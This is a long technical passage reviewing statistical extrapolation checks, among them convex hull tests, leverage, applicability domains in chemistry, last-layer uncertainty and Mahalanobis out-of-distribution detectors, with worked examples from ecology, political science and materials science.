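Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove when a detector that accepts only points in the convex hull of its sample will succeed. If the in-distribution cases have a convex support, that support contains every weighted average of its points, so the hull of any sample lies inside it. If the support of the OOD cases does not overlap it, the detector never accepts an OOD case, and its only errors are false alarms.

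If the in-distribution cases also have a probability density, the false alarm rate goes to zero as the sample grows. However, no sample size is large enough for every such distribution. In one of their examples, a small share ε of the cases lies inside a circle and the rest lie exactly on it. The sample's hull then contains at most a share ε of new cases, however large the sample is. This distribution has no density, but we can approximate it with one that does by spreading the cases over a very thin ring. The detector may then need an enormous sample.

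Both assumptions about the supports are doubtful for names. If the vectors of French film actors and American basketball players form separate clusters, the support of real people has a gap and isn't convex, so an invented person in the gap could pass the test. If the vector of an invented person such as Wilson Brown lies among those of real people, the supports aren't separate either.

### Does projecting first rescue the test?

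One remedy is to project the vectors onto their main principal components and test for hull membership there. Zeni and colleagues tried this with every number of components from a few up to 25. With two components, all their test cases were in the hull, but with 10 to 20 almost none were. For copper, nickel, germanium and silicon, a fair number stayed in the hull, but these cases were identical to ones in the training set.

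So with the same data, we can get almost any result by choosing the number of components. Accuracy isn't a convenient basis for that choice, because Zeni and colleagues' models needed so many components to reach their best accuracy that most test cases were outside the hull. Relation maps may have the same problem. Hernandez and colleagues' edits improved as the number of directions rose to about 256, and by the e^(d/2) formula, 256 dimensions would need about 4 × 10⁵⁵ reference people. With 500 people, the same formula allows at most about 12 dimensions.

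A linear projection can move a point into the hull but never out of it, because any weights that reproduce the point in the full space also reproduce it after the projection. A point outside the projected hull is therefore certain to be outside the full one. Grasselli and colleagues warn that plots in two or three dimensions can make in-distribution cases look out-of-distribution, but a hull test after a linear projection can only make the opposite error, which is to count a point as inside the hull when it is outside the full one.

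*Random projections for linear programming* (2017) proves that a point outside the hull stays outside after a random projection, with high probability, if we keep enough dimensions. Projecting onto principal components has no such guarantee. The number of dimensions the proof requires grows roughly with the fourth power of D/δ, where δ is the point's distance to the hull and D its distance to the farthest reference point, so a point half as far from the hull would need about sixteen times as many. The guarantee helps with points far outside the hull, but random projection doesn't reduce false alarms, because ordinary points outside the hull tend to stay outside too.

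The result of a hull test can depend heavily on the projection, as a small example with language data shows. *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) draws the hull of four English sentences in a space of principal components, and another hull around their human translations into Zulu. The aim is to machine-translate only English sentences inside the first hull, in the hope that their translations will be inside the second. Some of the ten other sentences closest to the centre of the English hull had translations outside the Zulu hull. Four points span at most three dimensions, so without the projection their hull would contain practically no other sentence.

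Projecting to fewer dimensions first makes the test usable, but the result depends largely on the projection. A more promising option is to compute the distance to the hull in the full space and calibrate it on held-out known people, as in the previous section. This distance is defined even when the hull has no volume.

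## How well have these checks predicted error in applied statistics?

Ecologists, political scientists and chemists have used leverage and convex hull tests on models with at most a few dozen variables, where the tests should work much better than in thousands of dimensions. Flagged predictions in these fields are often, but not always, less accurate than the others, and some well-known studies never measured the errors.

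### Counting animals where nobody looked

*On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions* (Conn, Johnson and Boveng, 2015) starts from a test by the statistician Dennis Cook that uses the largest leverage in the sample as its cutoff. Conn and colleagues call the accepted region the independent variable hull, although it is larger than the convex hull.

Ecologists often use models of counts or spatial models, for which leverage may not be well defined. Conn and colleagues therefore use the variance of the predicted mean, which in a linear regression is proportional to leverage. Location i is inside their generalized hull if

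var(λ̂ᵢ) ≤ max var(λ̂ₛ)

where λ̂ᵢ is the predicted mean count at location i, and the maximum is over all the surveyed locations s.

To test whether the check finds bad predictions, they simulated 100 landscapes of 900 grid cells each, where the number of animals depended on three habitat variables. A virtual survey counted the animals in a tenth of the area of each of 45 cells. One survey design spread these cells evenly over the landscape, and the other, a convenience sample, favoured cells near a base in the middle. They fitted three types of model to the counts, each using only two of the three habitat variables: a generalized linear model, a generalized additive model (which fits smooth curves) and a spatio-temporal regression model.

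With convenience samples, the linear and spatial models overestimated the total number of animals by about 30% on average. When Conn and colleagues added up only the cells inside the generalized hull, the average error was close to zero, with a slight tendency to underestimate. The additive model was less biased before this restriction. The median error was near zero even without the restriction, so the average bias came from a minority of landscapes with very large overestimates. In one of these, the estimate was 57% too high for the whole landscape and 16% too high for the cells inside the hull.

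This is good evidence that the check can reduce bias, because the true numbers were known. But the results are for totals, so we can't tell from them how many flagged cells had bad predictions, or how many bad predictions passed the check.

The check also depends on the size of the prediction. Count models usually predict the logarithm of the count (statisticians call this a log link), and the variance of the predicted count is then approximately

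var(λ̂) ≈ λ̂² var(log λ̂)

Conn and colleagues acknowledge that with a log link the check mainly catches predictions that are too high. Suppose the model predicts 20 animals in one cell and 0.2 in another, and log λ̂ has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The standard deviations of the predicted counts are then about 10 and 0.1. If the largest standard deviation among the surveyed cells is 4, the check flags only the first cell, although both predictions are uncertain by the same factor. If the second cell really contains 20 animals, the check misses the error. The tendency to flag high predictions may also explain the slight underestimates in the simulation, since leaving out those cells probably removes some correct predictions.

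### When nobody knows the right answer

Bartley and colleagues applied the variance check to lakes in 17 states of the American Northeast and Midwest. They checked joint predictions of nitrogen, phosphorus, chlorophyll and water clarity. They also checked predictions of nitrogen alone, using the variance conditional on any measurements of the other three at the same lake.

They compared four cutoffs, all calculated from lakes with measurements. The second is the largest variance left after removing lakes with unusually influential explanatory variables. The table gives the number of lakes flagged, out of 8,910 for the joint predictions and 5,031 for nitrogen.

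| Cutoff | All four outcomes, trace | All four outcomes, determinant | Nitrogen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest without influential lakes | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 99th percentile | 9 | 8 | 73 |
| 95th percentile | 33 | 37 | 386 |

The 386 lakes are 7.7% of the total, compared with 5% of the lakes used to set the cutoff, so the lakes that needed a nitrogen prediction were only a little more unusual than those with measurements. A decision tree showed which lakes the joint check was likely to flag, such as those with more than 26 kilometres of shoreline at an elevation of at least 279 metres. Bartley and colleagues suggest that some of these may be reservoirs, which could behave differently from natural lakes.

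These counts don't show whether the flagged predictions were wrong, because nobody had measured the values being predicted. To test the check, one would have to withhold the measurements for some unusual lakes and then predict them.

Another option is to see whether models agree. Conn and colleagues did this with ribbon seals, using photographs from ten flights over the Bering Sea in April 2012. At first, two of their three models predicted implausibly many seals along the southern edge of the study area, and most of these predictions were outside the generalized hull. Many were for open water, where the survey would have found no seals on ice. Conn and colleagues therefore added zero counts for cells with almost no ice and refitted the models. The table gives the new estimates with their 90% intervals. The estimates are not corrected for seals the survey missed.

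| Model | Whole study area | Only cells that no model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear | 64,800 (48,700–93,900) | 52,900 (41,800–69,600) |
| Generalized additive | 92,300 (63,100–129,400) | 59,100 (52,600–73,100) |
| Spatio-temporal | 63,700 (41,000–194,100) | 56,500 (39,400–135,400) |

For the whole area, the highest estimate is 45% above the lowest. Without the flagged cells, the difference is 12%. The models could still all be wrong in the same way, since they use the same explanatory variables, but the choice of model matters most in the flagged cells.

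### Why models disagree far from the data

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) proves that predictions farther from the data can depend more on the choice of model. One example uses American data to estimate how much a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points, or by 200. The same regression gives both estimates, and its confidence intervals, like leverage, don't account for the possibility that the regression has the wrong functional form.

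They define model dependence at a point **x** as the difference between the predictions of two models, g₁ and g₂, that fit about equally well near the centre of the data, **x***. Suppose the slopes of the two models never exceed L₁ and L₂. Then

|g₁(**x**) − g₂(**x**)| ≤ |g₁(**x***) − g₂(**x***)| + (L₁ + L₂)‖**x** − **x***‖

The first term on the right is close to zero because the models agree at the centre. The largest possible disagreement therefore grows in proportion to the distance from the centre.

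For example, we could fit children's heights with a straight line that rises 6 cm a year, or with a curve that never rises faster than that and levels off at 170 cm. If both give 125 cm at age seven and a half, they can differ by at most 30 cm at age ten and 390 cm at age forty. At forty the line gives 320 cm, so the actual difference is 150 cm.

The proof gives only an upper limit on how much two models can disagree, so they may still agree far from the data, and both may be wrong. We usually can't calculate the limit either, because nobody knows how steep a plausible model's slope could be.

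King and Zeng propose two ways of measuring how far a question is from the data. One is the convex hull test, which they made practical for political scientists by turning it into a linear program. The other uses a version of Gower distance, which is the average difference between two cases across K variables, with each difference divided by that variable's range r_k:

G² = (1/K) Σ |x_ik − x_jk|/r_k

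A distance of 0.3 means that the two cases are, on average, 30% of the way across the data from each other. The rule of thumb is to calculate the share of cases that are closer to the new point than the "geometric variability", which is roughly the average distance between pairs of cases.

Gower distance works with yes-or-no variables as well as continuous ones, but it ignores correlations. In the six-point example from the section on leverage, the average Gower distance between pairs is 0.45. Three of the six reference points are within 0.45 of (1.5, −1.5), but only one is within 0.45 of (3, 3). Gower distance therefore makes (1.5, −1.5) look better supported than (3, 3), even though its leverage is more than four times as high.

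King and Zeng applied both tests to data that political scientists had used to predict state collapse. They asked what would happen if every full democracy became an autocracy and vice versa, with everything else unchanged. Only 28.4% of the 5,814 cases, each one country in one year, were inside the hull after the change. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside because there had been autocracies that resembled it in other ways, while Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside.

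The share of cases inside the hull depended on the direction and size of the change. About 53% of the democracies were inside after becoming autocracies, compared with 18% of the autocracies after becoming full democracies. When the autocracies became only partial democracies, 62% were inside. Even for these smaller changes, on average only 4.2% of the data were within a Gower distance of 0.1 of a case, so a case inside the hull can still have few close neighbours.

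Because these calculations ignore the outcome, they can't show that any published estimate of the effects of democracy is wrong.

### Do the tests indicate bias?

In a 2008 comment, Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides argued that King and Zeng's tests are too conservative. In their Monte Carlo simulations, treatment was assigned at random, so comparing the treated and untreated groups gives an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect. Yet the hull test still classified more cases as outside the hull as the sample shrank or the number of variables grew. A large share of cases outside the hull is therefore not a reliable sign of bias.

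King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, reply that the tests measure how much a conclusion depends on the model, given the available data. They repeated the simulation and calculated the average distance from each case to the nearest case in the other group. This distance also grew with fewer cases or more variables, so the hull test was detecting a real lack of comparable cases. For example, dividing each of ten variables into ten bands gives ten billion combinations, of which a thousand cases can fill only a tiny fraction.

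Much of the disagreement is about what "unbiased" means for a single study. If a coin flip assigns patients to a treatment, the groups are alike on average over many repetitions. But in one trial, most of the healthy patients could end up in the treated group and most of the sick ones in the other. The estimate from that trial then depends heavily on how the model adjusts for health, even though the procedure is unbiased in the long run. Pairing similar patients before flipping the coin avoids the problem.

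The two sides also define extrapolation differently. Sambanis and Michaelides define it as prediction outside the support of the population. King and Zeng object that this support is almost never known and may be much larger than the region with data. For example, suppose the observed values are 0, 1 and 3, and we assume the population has a Poisson distribution. That distribution covers all whole numbers from zero upwards, so a prediction at 200 would not count as extrapolation. King and Zeng concede that their own tests may be too conservative for a researcher who knows the population and the form of the relation.

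The simulations show that predictions outside the hull need not be biased, and the reply doesn't refute this. King and Zeng show that such predictions rest on few comparable cases and leave more room for models to disagree. Neither their proof nor their repeated simulation shows how much larger the errors are in practice.

Passing the tests doesn't rule out bias either. King and Zeng (2006) divide the bias of an estimated causal effect into four parts: bias from omitting relevant variables, from controlling for consequences of the treatment, from using the wrong functional form within the range of the data, and from extrapolating beyond that range. The hull test is relevant only to the last.

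### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists can often check a model's predictions by holding back some compounds whose properties they have measured. They call the region where they trust a model its applicability domain. *QSAR Models for Climate Impact Assessment* explains that European Chemicals Agency guidelines require a clearly defined domain, and that regulators should not rely on predictions outside it. However, there is no single agreed way to define the domain.

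According to *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024), a good measure rises with the error rate. This only has to hold on average, so some predictions inside the domain can still be worse than some outside it.

The Williams plot, a common tool, shows each compound's leverage on one axis and its standardized residual on the other. The standardized residual is the measured value minus the predicted one, divided by the typical size of such errors. A compound is inside the domain if its leverage is below the threshold and its residual is within three standard deviations of zero.

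Tiwari, Mądra-Gackowska and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data*, used leverage to define the domain of a model that predicts how readily a compound enters the brain. They trained the model on 740 compounds with 40 descriptors each, which gives a leverage threshold of 3 × 41/740 = 0.166. The domain included 199 of the 212 test compounds. The root mean square error, measured on the base-10 logarithm of the brain-to-blood concentration ratio, was 0.435 inside the domain and 0.960 outside it. A typical prediction was therefore wrong by a factor of about 2.7 inside the domain and 9 outside it.

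This comparison is partly circular, although Tiwari and colleagues take it as confirmation that the boundary separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones. Only nine of the 13 compounds outside the domain had high leverage. The other four were outside because their prediction errors were large, so they were bound to raise that group's error.

As a rough estimate, if the standard deviation used for the residuals was close to the model's overall test error of 0.474, each of those four compounds had an error of at least 1.42. Together, they would account for at least two thirds of the squared error outside the domain. The nine high-leverage compounds would then have a root mean square error of at most 0.66, compared with at least 0.47 for the 203 compounds below the leverage threshold. Leverage may have picked out somewhat worse predictions, but the evidence is much weaker than the original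 comparison suggests.

The residual criterion also requires the measurement that the model is supposed to replace, so only leverage can give a warning about a new compound in advance.

In Li and colleagues' study of proteins on nanoparticles, leverage did not separate good predictions from bad ones. Their networks explained 67% of the variation in protein abundance for samples below the leverage threshold and 66% for the ten samples above it. These figures combine training and test samples, and ten samples are too few to rule out a difference.

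They used a different measure for the related task of predicting whether a protein sticks to a particle at all. They calculated each sample's average distance to its five nearest training samples and set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the training values. The networks had an AUROC of 0.97 inside the domain and 0.90 outside it, although accuracy only dropped from 90% to 88%. This doesn't prove that nearest-neighbour distance is better than leverage, because the tasks and models were different. But nearest-neighbour distance can identify gaps between groups of training samples, which leverage may miss. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly recommends estimating the density of the training data, because the region where a model works well may have several separate parts.

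### What to do about a flagged prediction

In all these fields, a flag means the prediction depends more on the model's assumptions than on nearby data. The prediction can still be accurate if those assumptions hold at the flagged point. A better fit to the existing data won't show whether they hold, because models that fit equally well can give different predictions there. King and Zeng conclude that only better data, better theory or a different question can help.

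Leaving out the flagged cases changes what is being estimated. In the seal study, it would have limited the estimate of seal numbers to part of the Bering Sea and made it difficult to compare years. Conn and colleagues preferred to add what they already knew about seals and ice. They also suggest using the variance check before a survey to find where new observations would be most useful.

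## Does leverage flag extrapolation in features a network has learned?

Most neural networks that predict a number end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the input into a vector of features, **f**, and the last layer outputs a weighted sum of these features. The last layer is therefore a linear regression on learned features, and we can compute leverage from them in the usual way.

In some respects, the last layer suits leverage better than a relation map does. The last layer is part of the network's own computation, whereas researchers fit a relation map from outside. Anyone who has the complete training set can also use it as the reference sample, and it usually contains far more cases than the last layer has features.

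### Leverage and the Bayesian last layer

Let F be the matrix of training features, with one row per training case. A Bayesian last layer applies the Bayesian reading of ridge leverage to these features, treating them as fixed and the last layer's weights as uncertain. With prior variance τ² for each weight and noise variance σ², the two formulas are:

| Last-layer leverage, with penalty λ | Variance of the prediction from a Bayesian last layer |
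|---|---|
| h_λ = **f**'(F'F + λI)⁻¹**f** | v = **f**'(F'F/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹**f** |

If λ = σ²/τ², then v = σ²h_λ, so the two rank cases in the same order.

Leverage computed on measured variables doesn't depend on the responses. Leverage computed on learned features depends on them indirectly, because the network used the responses to learn those features. The same case can therefore have different leverages in two networks that learn different tasks from the same inputs.

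A language model also ends in a linear layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector that enters this layer encodes the whole prompt, so Ha Songmin's last-layer leverage could differ between the native language question and the occupation question, whereas the vector of the name alone gave the same leverage for both. However, the model turns the scores into probabilities, so σ²h_λ would be at best a rough guide to the uncertainty of its answer.

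### Prediction rigidity

*A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks* (Bigi, Chong and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula from a different question. Suppose we force the prediction at one point to change by δ and let the weights adjust to fit the training data as well as possible given that change. If the training error hardly rises, the data did little to determine that prediction.

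In an ordinary linear regression, changing the prediction at a point by δ raises the sum of squared errors by at least δ²/h, where h is the leverage at that point. In the six-point example, the leverage at the centre is 1/6, so changing the prediction there by 1 adds at least 6 to the sum. Shifting the whole fit by 1 achieves this minimum, adding 1 for each of the six points. At (1.5, −1.5), where the leverage is 4.67, the minimum increase for the same change is 0.21. Bigi and colleagues call the curvature of this minimum increase, as a function of δ, the prediction rigidity, and it is inversely proportional to leverage.

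For a neural network they apply the idea to the last layer only, and estimate the variance of a prediction as

α²**f**'(F'F + ς²I)⁻¹**f**

The small constant ς² has the role of λ. The factor α² comes from errors on held-out data and doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for every case. The method needs one extra pass through the training data and works on a network that somebody else has trained. Its main competitor, the deep ensemble, trains several networks from different starting points and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree.

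On nine standard regression datasets, Bigi and colleagues compared the methods by how well the predicted distributions fitted the test responses. Their method did better than deep ensembles on two datasets and worse on seven, though often only slightly. This score also rewards accurate predictions, so a better score may partly reflect a more accurate network rather than better uncertainty estimates. On the Energy dataset, where their method did better, its network had a typical error of 0.49, compared with 2.09 for the ensemble.

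Another of their tests is closer to extrapolation. They trained a network on Californian houses far from the ocean and applied it to houses near the ocean. The estimated uncertainty was higher for the houses near the ocean, and its averages over groups of 100 houses matched the actual squared errors well. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for individual predictions.

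Chemists have since adopted the method. PET-MAD, which predicts energies and forces for a wide range of materials, uses it to estimate the uncertainty of its energy predictions. But Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) found that it worked badly on their own models, and they propose a different measure in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*.

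### An extrapolation grade for atoms

Their models, called GRACE, predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, for much of the periodic table. In a simulation, a few atoms near a defect may be in unfamiliar surroundings while all the others are in ordinary ones, so Lysogorskiy and colleagues score each atom separately. They call the score the CALM grade, for "calibrated Mahalanobis". In a GRACE model with two layers, it works as follows:

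1. Take the 7,194 numbers with which the network describes an atom's surroundings, and rescale this vector to length 1.
2. Reduce it to 128 numbers with a fixed random projection. Then add the logarithms of three lengths that the rescaling removed, which makes 131 features.
3. For each chemical element, divide the training atoms into clusters, and calculate the mean and covariance matrix of each cluster.
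4. For a new atom, find the nearest cluster mean and compute the Mahalanobis distance from it.
5. Divide this distance by the cluster's threshold, which is the median distance of its training atoms plus three standard deviations, estimated in a way that outliers hardly affect.

A grade above 1 counts as extrapolation. Between 2% and 5% of the training atoms are above 1 themselves.

The grade is a Mahalanobis distance, so within a cluster it ranks atoms in the same order as leverage would in a regression with an intercept, fitted to that cluster's atoms. Using clusters keeps atoms in the gaps between groups of training atoms from getting low grades. But the network does not fit these regressions, and the features come from before its last layer, so the grade does not estimate the variance of the network's predictions.

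Lysogorskiy and colleagues also tested D-optimality, an older grade closely related to leverage. It selects about as many training atoms as there are features, so that their vectors span a large volume. It then writes the new atom's vector as a weighted sum of theirs, and the grade is the largest absolute weight. Leverage based on the same atoms would be the sum of the squared weights.

For the comparison, they trained a GRACE model on 30,000 structures from OMat24, a large collection of inorganic materials. They then measured the rank correlation between each score and the error in the predicted force on each atom, using one test set from OMat24 and another from SMAX, a collection with more extreme structures.

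| Score | Features | Correlation on OMat24 | Correlation on SMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM grade | The 131 features | 0.376 | 0.539 |
| CALM grade | Last hidden layer | 0.184 | 0.468 |
| D-optimality, per cluster | The 131 features | 0.284 | 0.514 |
| D-optimality, per element | The 131 features | 0.178 | 0.444 |
| D-optimality, per element | Last hidden layer | 0.077 | 0.380 |
| Last-layer prediction rigidity | Last hidden layer | −0.052 | 0.111 |
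| Disagreement of three networks | – | 0.722 | 0.846 |

The choice of features matters at least as much as the choice of formula. Computing the CALM grade from the 131 features instead of the last hidden layer doubles its correlation on OMat24. The last hidden layer has 65 features, but the network computes them all from only 17 numbers, so atoms in quite different surroundings can look the same in that layer.

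Prediction rigidity, the only score in the table that is strictly last-layer leverage, did worst. Its AUROC for finding errors above 1 eV/Å on OMat24 was 0.514, compared with 0.763 for the CALM grade. This may be partly due to rounding errors, because only 43 of the 65 directions have more than a millionth of the variation of the largest one. Bigi and colleagues also tested their method on the energies of whole molecules, which is an easier target than the force on a single atom. The result is strong evidence against last-layer leverage in this network, but weaker evidence against it in general.

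The ensemble was far better than any other score. It needs three networks, while the CALM grade adds from under 1% to about 6% to the computation a simulation needs. The ensemble also has an advantage in this test because it measures disagreement about the force, and the test counts force errors.

### A good correlation can hide a blind spot

One variant of the grade leaves out the rescaling in step 1. It correlates slightly better with the errors, at 0.383 on OMat24 and 0.600 on SMAX, but Lysogorskiy and colleagues rejected it because of a test on perfect crystals of six elements. They moved the atoms apart until each had lost its neighbours, and the variant failed to flag the stretched crystals for all six elements.

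As the neighbours disappear, the vector that describes them shrinks towards zero. The training vectors vary so much in length that zero is well inside their spread, so the Mahalanobis distance remains small. The logarithms in step 2 solve this, because the logarithm of the vector's length goes to minus infinity as the length goes to zero. A comparison based on errors alone would have favoured the variant without the logarithms, which fails to detect missing neighbours.

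In another test with a known answer, they trained a model on molybdenum alloys with at most 25% tungsten. The two metals have the same crystal structure and almost the same spacing between atoms, so adding tungsten changes the chemistry but hardly changes the geometry. From pure molybdenum to pure tungsten, the average grade rose from 0.61 to 1.96 and the average force error rose from 0.045 to 0.099 eV/Å. The grade therefore responds to chemical novelty, although the force error only about doubled here.

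The boundary at 1 separates better predictions from worse ones, but not cleanly. On SMAX, 69% of the atoms above it and 30% of those below it had force errors over 0.5 eV/Å. On OMat24, the figures were 32% and 13%.

The grade also depends on the training data, as it should. A larger GRACE model trained on OMat24 placed 28.9% of SMAX atoms above the boundary, using a version of the grade that averages over neighbouring atoms. The share was 3.0% for a model of the same design trained on both OMat24 and SMAX.

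The benefit is smaller when the new cases resemble the training data. In a benchmark of 215,488 candidate crystals, discarding the 20% with a grade above 1 reduced the average energy error only from 17.7 to 16.3 meV per atom. In a second benchmark, on how well 103 materials conduct heat, only two had a grade above 1, and the model predicted both accurately. A stricter cutoff of 0.5 kept half of the materials and reduced the error from 0.121 to 0.104. Only one of 200 random selections of the same size had an error that low, so the grade was also informative below the official cutoff of 1.

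The grade can also guide the collection of new data, much as Conn and colleagues suggested using variance to decide where to survey animals next. Lysogorskiy and colleagues ran simulations of aluminium with an extra force that pushed the atoms towards higher grades, and added 200 of the resulting structures to the training set. The force error for liquid aluminium was 18.4 meV/Å with these structures, compared with 37.9 meV/Å with 200 structures from an ordinary simulation. Below about 700 kelvin, the ordinary structures were slightly better because they covered that region more densely.

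### Wider intervals where leverage is high

An ordinary 90% conformal interval has the same width everywhere, because it comes from the error size that 90% of the held-out cases don't exceed. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* divides each held-out error by √(1 + h) first, which gives a different size q, and the interval becomes

prediction ± q√(1 + h)

The square root is there because a regression's prediction error has variance σ²(1 + h). Both the ordinary and the weighted intervals contain the true response at least 90% of the time on average, if the new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. But the ordinary intervals contain it too rarely at high leverage and too often at low leverage. In simulated linear regressions with constant noise, weighting reduced the difference in coverage between low-leverage and high-leverage cases from 4.5 percentage points to 0.1,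 without changing the intervals' average width.

The gain was smaller for neural networks, with leverage computed from the last layer. Over ten simulated datasets for each relation, the average difference in coverage fell from 5.1 to 2.9 points when the true relation was a sum of sine curves, and from 2.8 to 2.2 points when it was linear. On real data about computer activity, with a linear model, the difference fell only from 18.9 to 18.8 points, presumably because the noise varied for reasons that have little to do with leverage.

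The gain is also limited because leverage is usually tiny when the training set is large. With 128 features and 100,000 training cases, the average leverage is about 0.0013, so the factor √(1 + h) widens a typical interval by less than 0.1%. A case with a leverage of 1 would get an interval 41% wider, but such a case may well come from a different population, and then the 90% guarantee does not apply.

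### From the last layer to every layer

We can extend leverage to the whole network by replacing the features with a gradient. Let **g** be the vector that gives the change in the prediction for a small change in each of the network's weights. For a weight in the last layer, this is simply the feature that the weight multiplies, so **f** is one part of **g**. If the weights change only a little, the prediction changes approximately linearly, and the network behaves like a regression on **g**. With G as the matrix of training gradients, its leverage is

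**g**'(G'G + λI)⁻¹**g**

According to *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026), statisticians were already calculating confidence intervals for small networks in this way in 1996 and 2000. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour applied a related idea to extrapolation in 2019, under the name "local ensembles". Many settings of the weights may fit the training data about as well as the ones that training found. The method estimates how much a prediction would vary among these settings by measuring the part of **g** in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss. This measure resembles a point's distance outside the main directions of a reference sample, but in the space of gradients.

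G'G is too large to use directly for a large network, because it has a row and a column for each of the network's billions of weights. Nodet and George therefore approximate it with a separate block for each layer, which ignores interactions between layers, and simplify the blocks further.

They compare two estimates of the variance. The first assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. The second instead uses each training case's own squared error, calculated as if the network had not trained on that case. The second estimate therefore depends on the training labels, which leverage ignores, and it rises where those labels are unreliable. When they gave random labels to one type of image in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the ratio of the second estimate to the first identified that type with an AUROC of 0.97. When they instead removed a type from the training data, the first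 estimate detected it with an AUROC of 0.80.

They also measured how well each estimate predicts which CIFAR-10 photographs a network will misclassify. The table gives the AUROC for two kinds of image network.

| Estimate | Layers | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | Last only | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constant noise | All | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Individual errors | Last only | 0.82 | 0.71 |
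| Individual errors | All | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | All | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Using all layers helped in every case, and most of all for the constant-noise estimate in the ResNet. This estimate is not quite leverage, though. It is

σ²**g**'(G'G + λI)⁻¹G'G(G'G + λI)⁻¹**g**

and the additional G'G in the middle makes it zero in any direction that the training data never covered. For the point (1, 0, 5) in the earlier three-variable example, with λ = 1 and σ² = 1, the formula gives 0.25, the same as for a reference point, while ridge leverage gives 25.5. The last-layer version in the table may have done badly partly for this reason. The photographs also came from the same collection as the training images, so the test was about ordinary mistakes and not about extrapolation.

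### Is the last layer enough?

Last-layer methods treat the features as fixed, but a network trained on slightly different data would have learned slightly different features. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that these methods therefore understate uncertainty. They propose a correction that needs little more computation than a standard Bayesian last layer.

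Their method splits the gradient **g** into the last-layer features **f** and the remainder **m**, which comes from the earlier layers. It then uses the training data to find the matrix A for which A**f** is the best linear approximation of **m**. Replacing **m** with A**f** in the variance formula leaves a calculation with only as many dimensions as the last layer:

**f**'(F'F/σ² + (I + A'A)⁻¹)⁻¹**f**

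A standard Bayesian last layer with τ² = 1 uses I where the corrected version uses (I + A'A)⁻¹. The correction therefore amounts to a wider prior on the last layer's weights, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the correction never lowers the variance.

With a single feature, f = 1, σ² = 1 and A'A = 3, the correction raises the variance from 1 to 4 if the training data contain no information about the weight (F'F = 0), but by less than 1% if F'F = 100. It adds the most uncertainty in directions the data hardly cover, as a check for extrapolation should.

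It outperformed a standard Bayesian last layer in all their main comparisons. When they trained a network on red wines and used the variance to detect white wines, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.96. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for detecting photographs of house numbers, and from 0.62 to 0.65 for detecting other everyday objects. In the hardest version of a task where a program must explore to find a rare reward, the program lost about 60% less reward.

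*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Wilson and colleagues compared regressions on **f** and on **g**, both in theory and in experiments. Their theory uses a standard measure of how well a Bayesian model accounts for the data, and applies to networks with random weights whose width grows in proportion to the number of training cases. The regression on **f** was at a disadvantage only when there were far more training cases than the network was wide, and in their experiments this disadvantage disappeared after training. Across regression, classification and language tasks, the last layer estimated uncertainty as well as the whole network did, with much less computation. They believe the uncertainty lies mostly in how the network uses its features rather than in the features themselves.

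The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that their correction is better than a standard last layer, but some of the improvement could come from the wider prior, which a last-layer method can also get by lowering λ. Separating the two explanations would require tuning λ for each method before comparing them. The results of Nodet and George favour using all layers, but they come from different formulas and from ordinary test images.

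The corrected variance still depends on the input only through **f**. If two inputs have the same last-layer features, they get the same uncertainty, even if their features in earlier layers differ. The full gradient could differ between them. This matters for a network like GRACE, which compresses its information about an atom into 17 numbers before its last layers. Bigi and colleagues expect their method to work best when the last layer is wide, and the theory of Wilson and colleagues also assumes wide networks. Last-layer features may therefore still be good enough in other networks, despite the poor result for prediction rigidity in GRACE.

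## How do classical checks compare with modern out-of-distribution detectors?

Researchers developed most out-of-distribution detectors for image classifiers, whose training images have class labels. One leading family of detectors adds these labels to Mahalanobis distance, measuring how far an image's features are from the nearest class mean instead of the overall mean. Other detectors use the classifier's confidence, comparisons with individual training images, or the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data. Most of these also have a classical counterpart.

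### Mahalanobis distance with class labels

The standard method comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features that enter its last layer.
2. Average the features of each class c to get the class mean **μ**_c.
3. Subtract each image's class mean from its features, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences.
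4. For a new image with features **z**, compute the squared distance to every class mean, MD_c² = (**z** − **μ**_c)'Σ⁻¹(**z** − **μ**_c).
5. Use the smallest of these distances as the score.

The shared covariance matrix comes from discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a normal distribution with its own mean and a common covariance. Under that model, the class probabilities have the same form as a neural classifier's output. Lee and colleagues therefore expected features to be roughly normal within each class. This argument is weak because other distributions can lead to the same output, but they also found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the network's own prediction.

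The class-wise score is also a form of leverage. Suppose we fit a regression on the features with a separate intercept for each class. Subtracting the class means splits X'X into blocks, just as subtracting the overall mean did in the ordinary case. If we treat the new image as a member of class c, its leverage is

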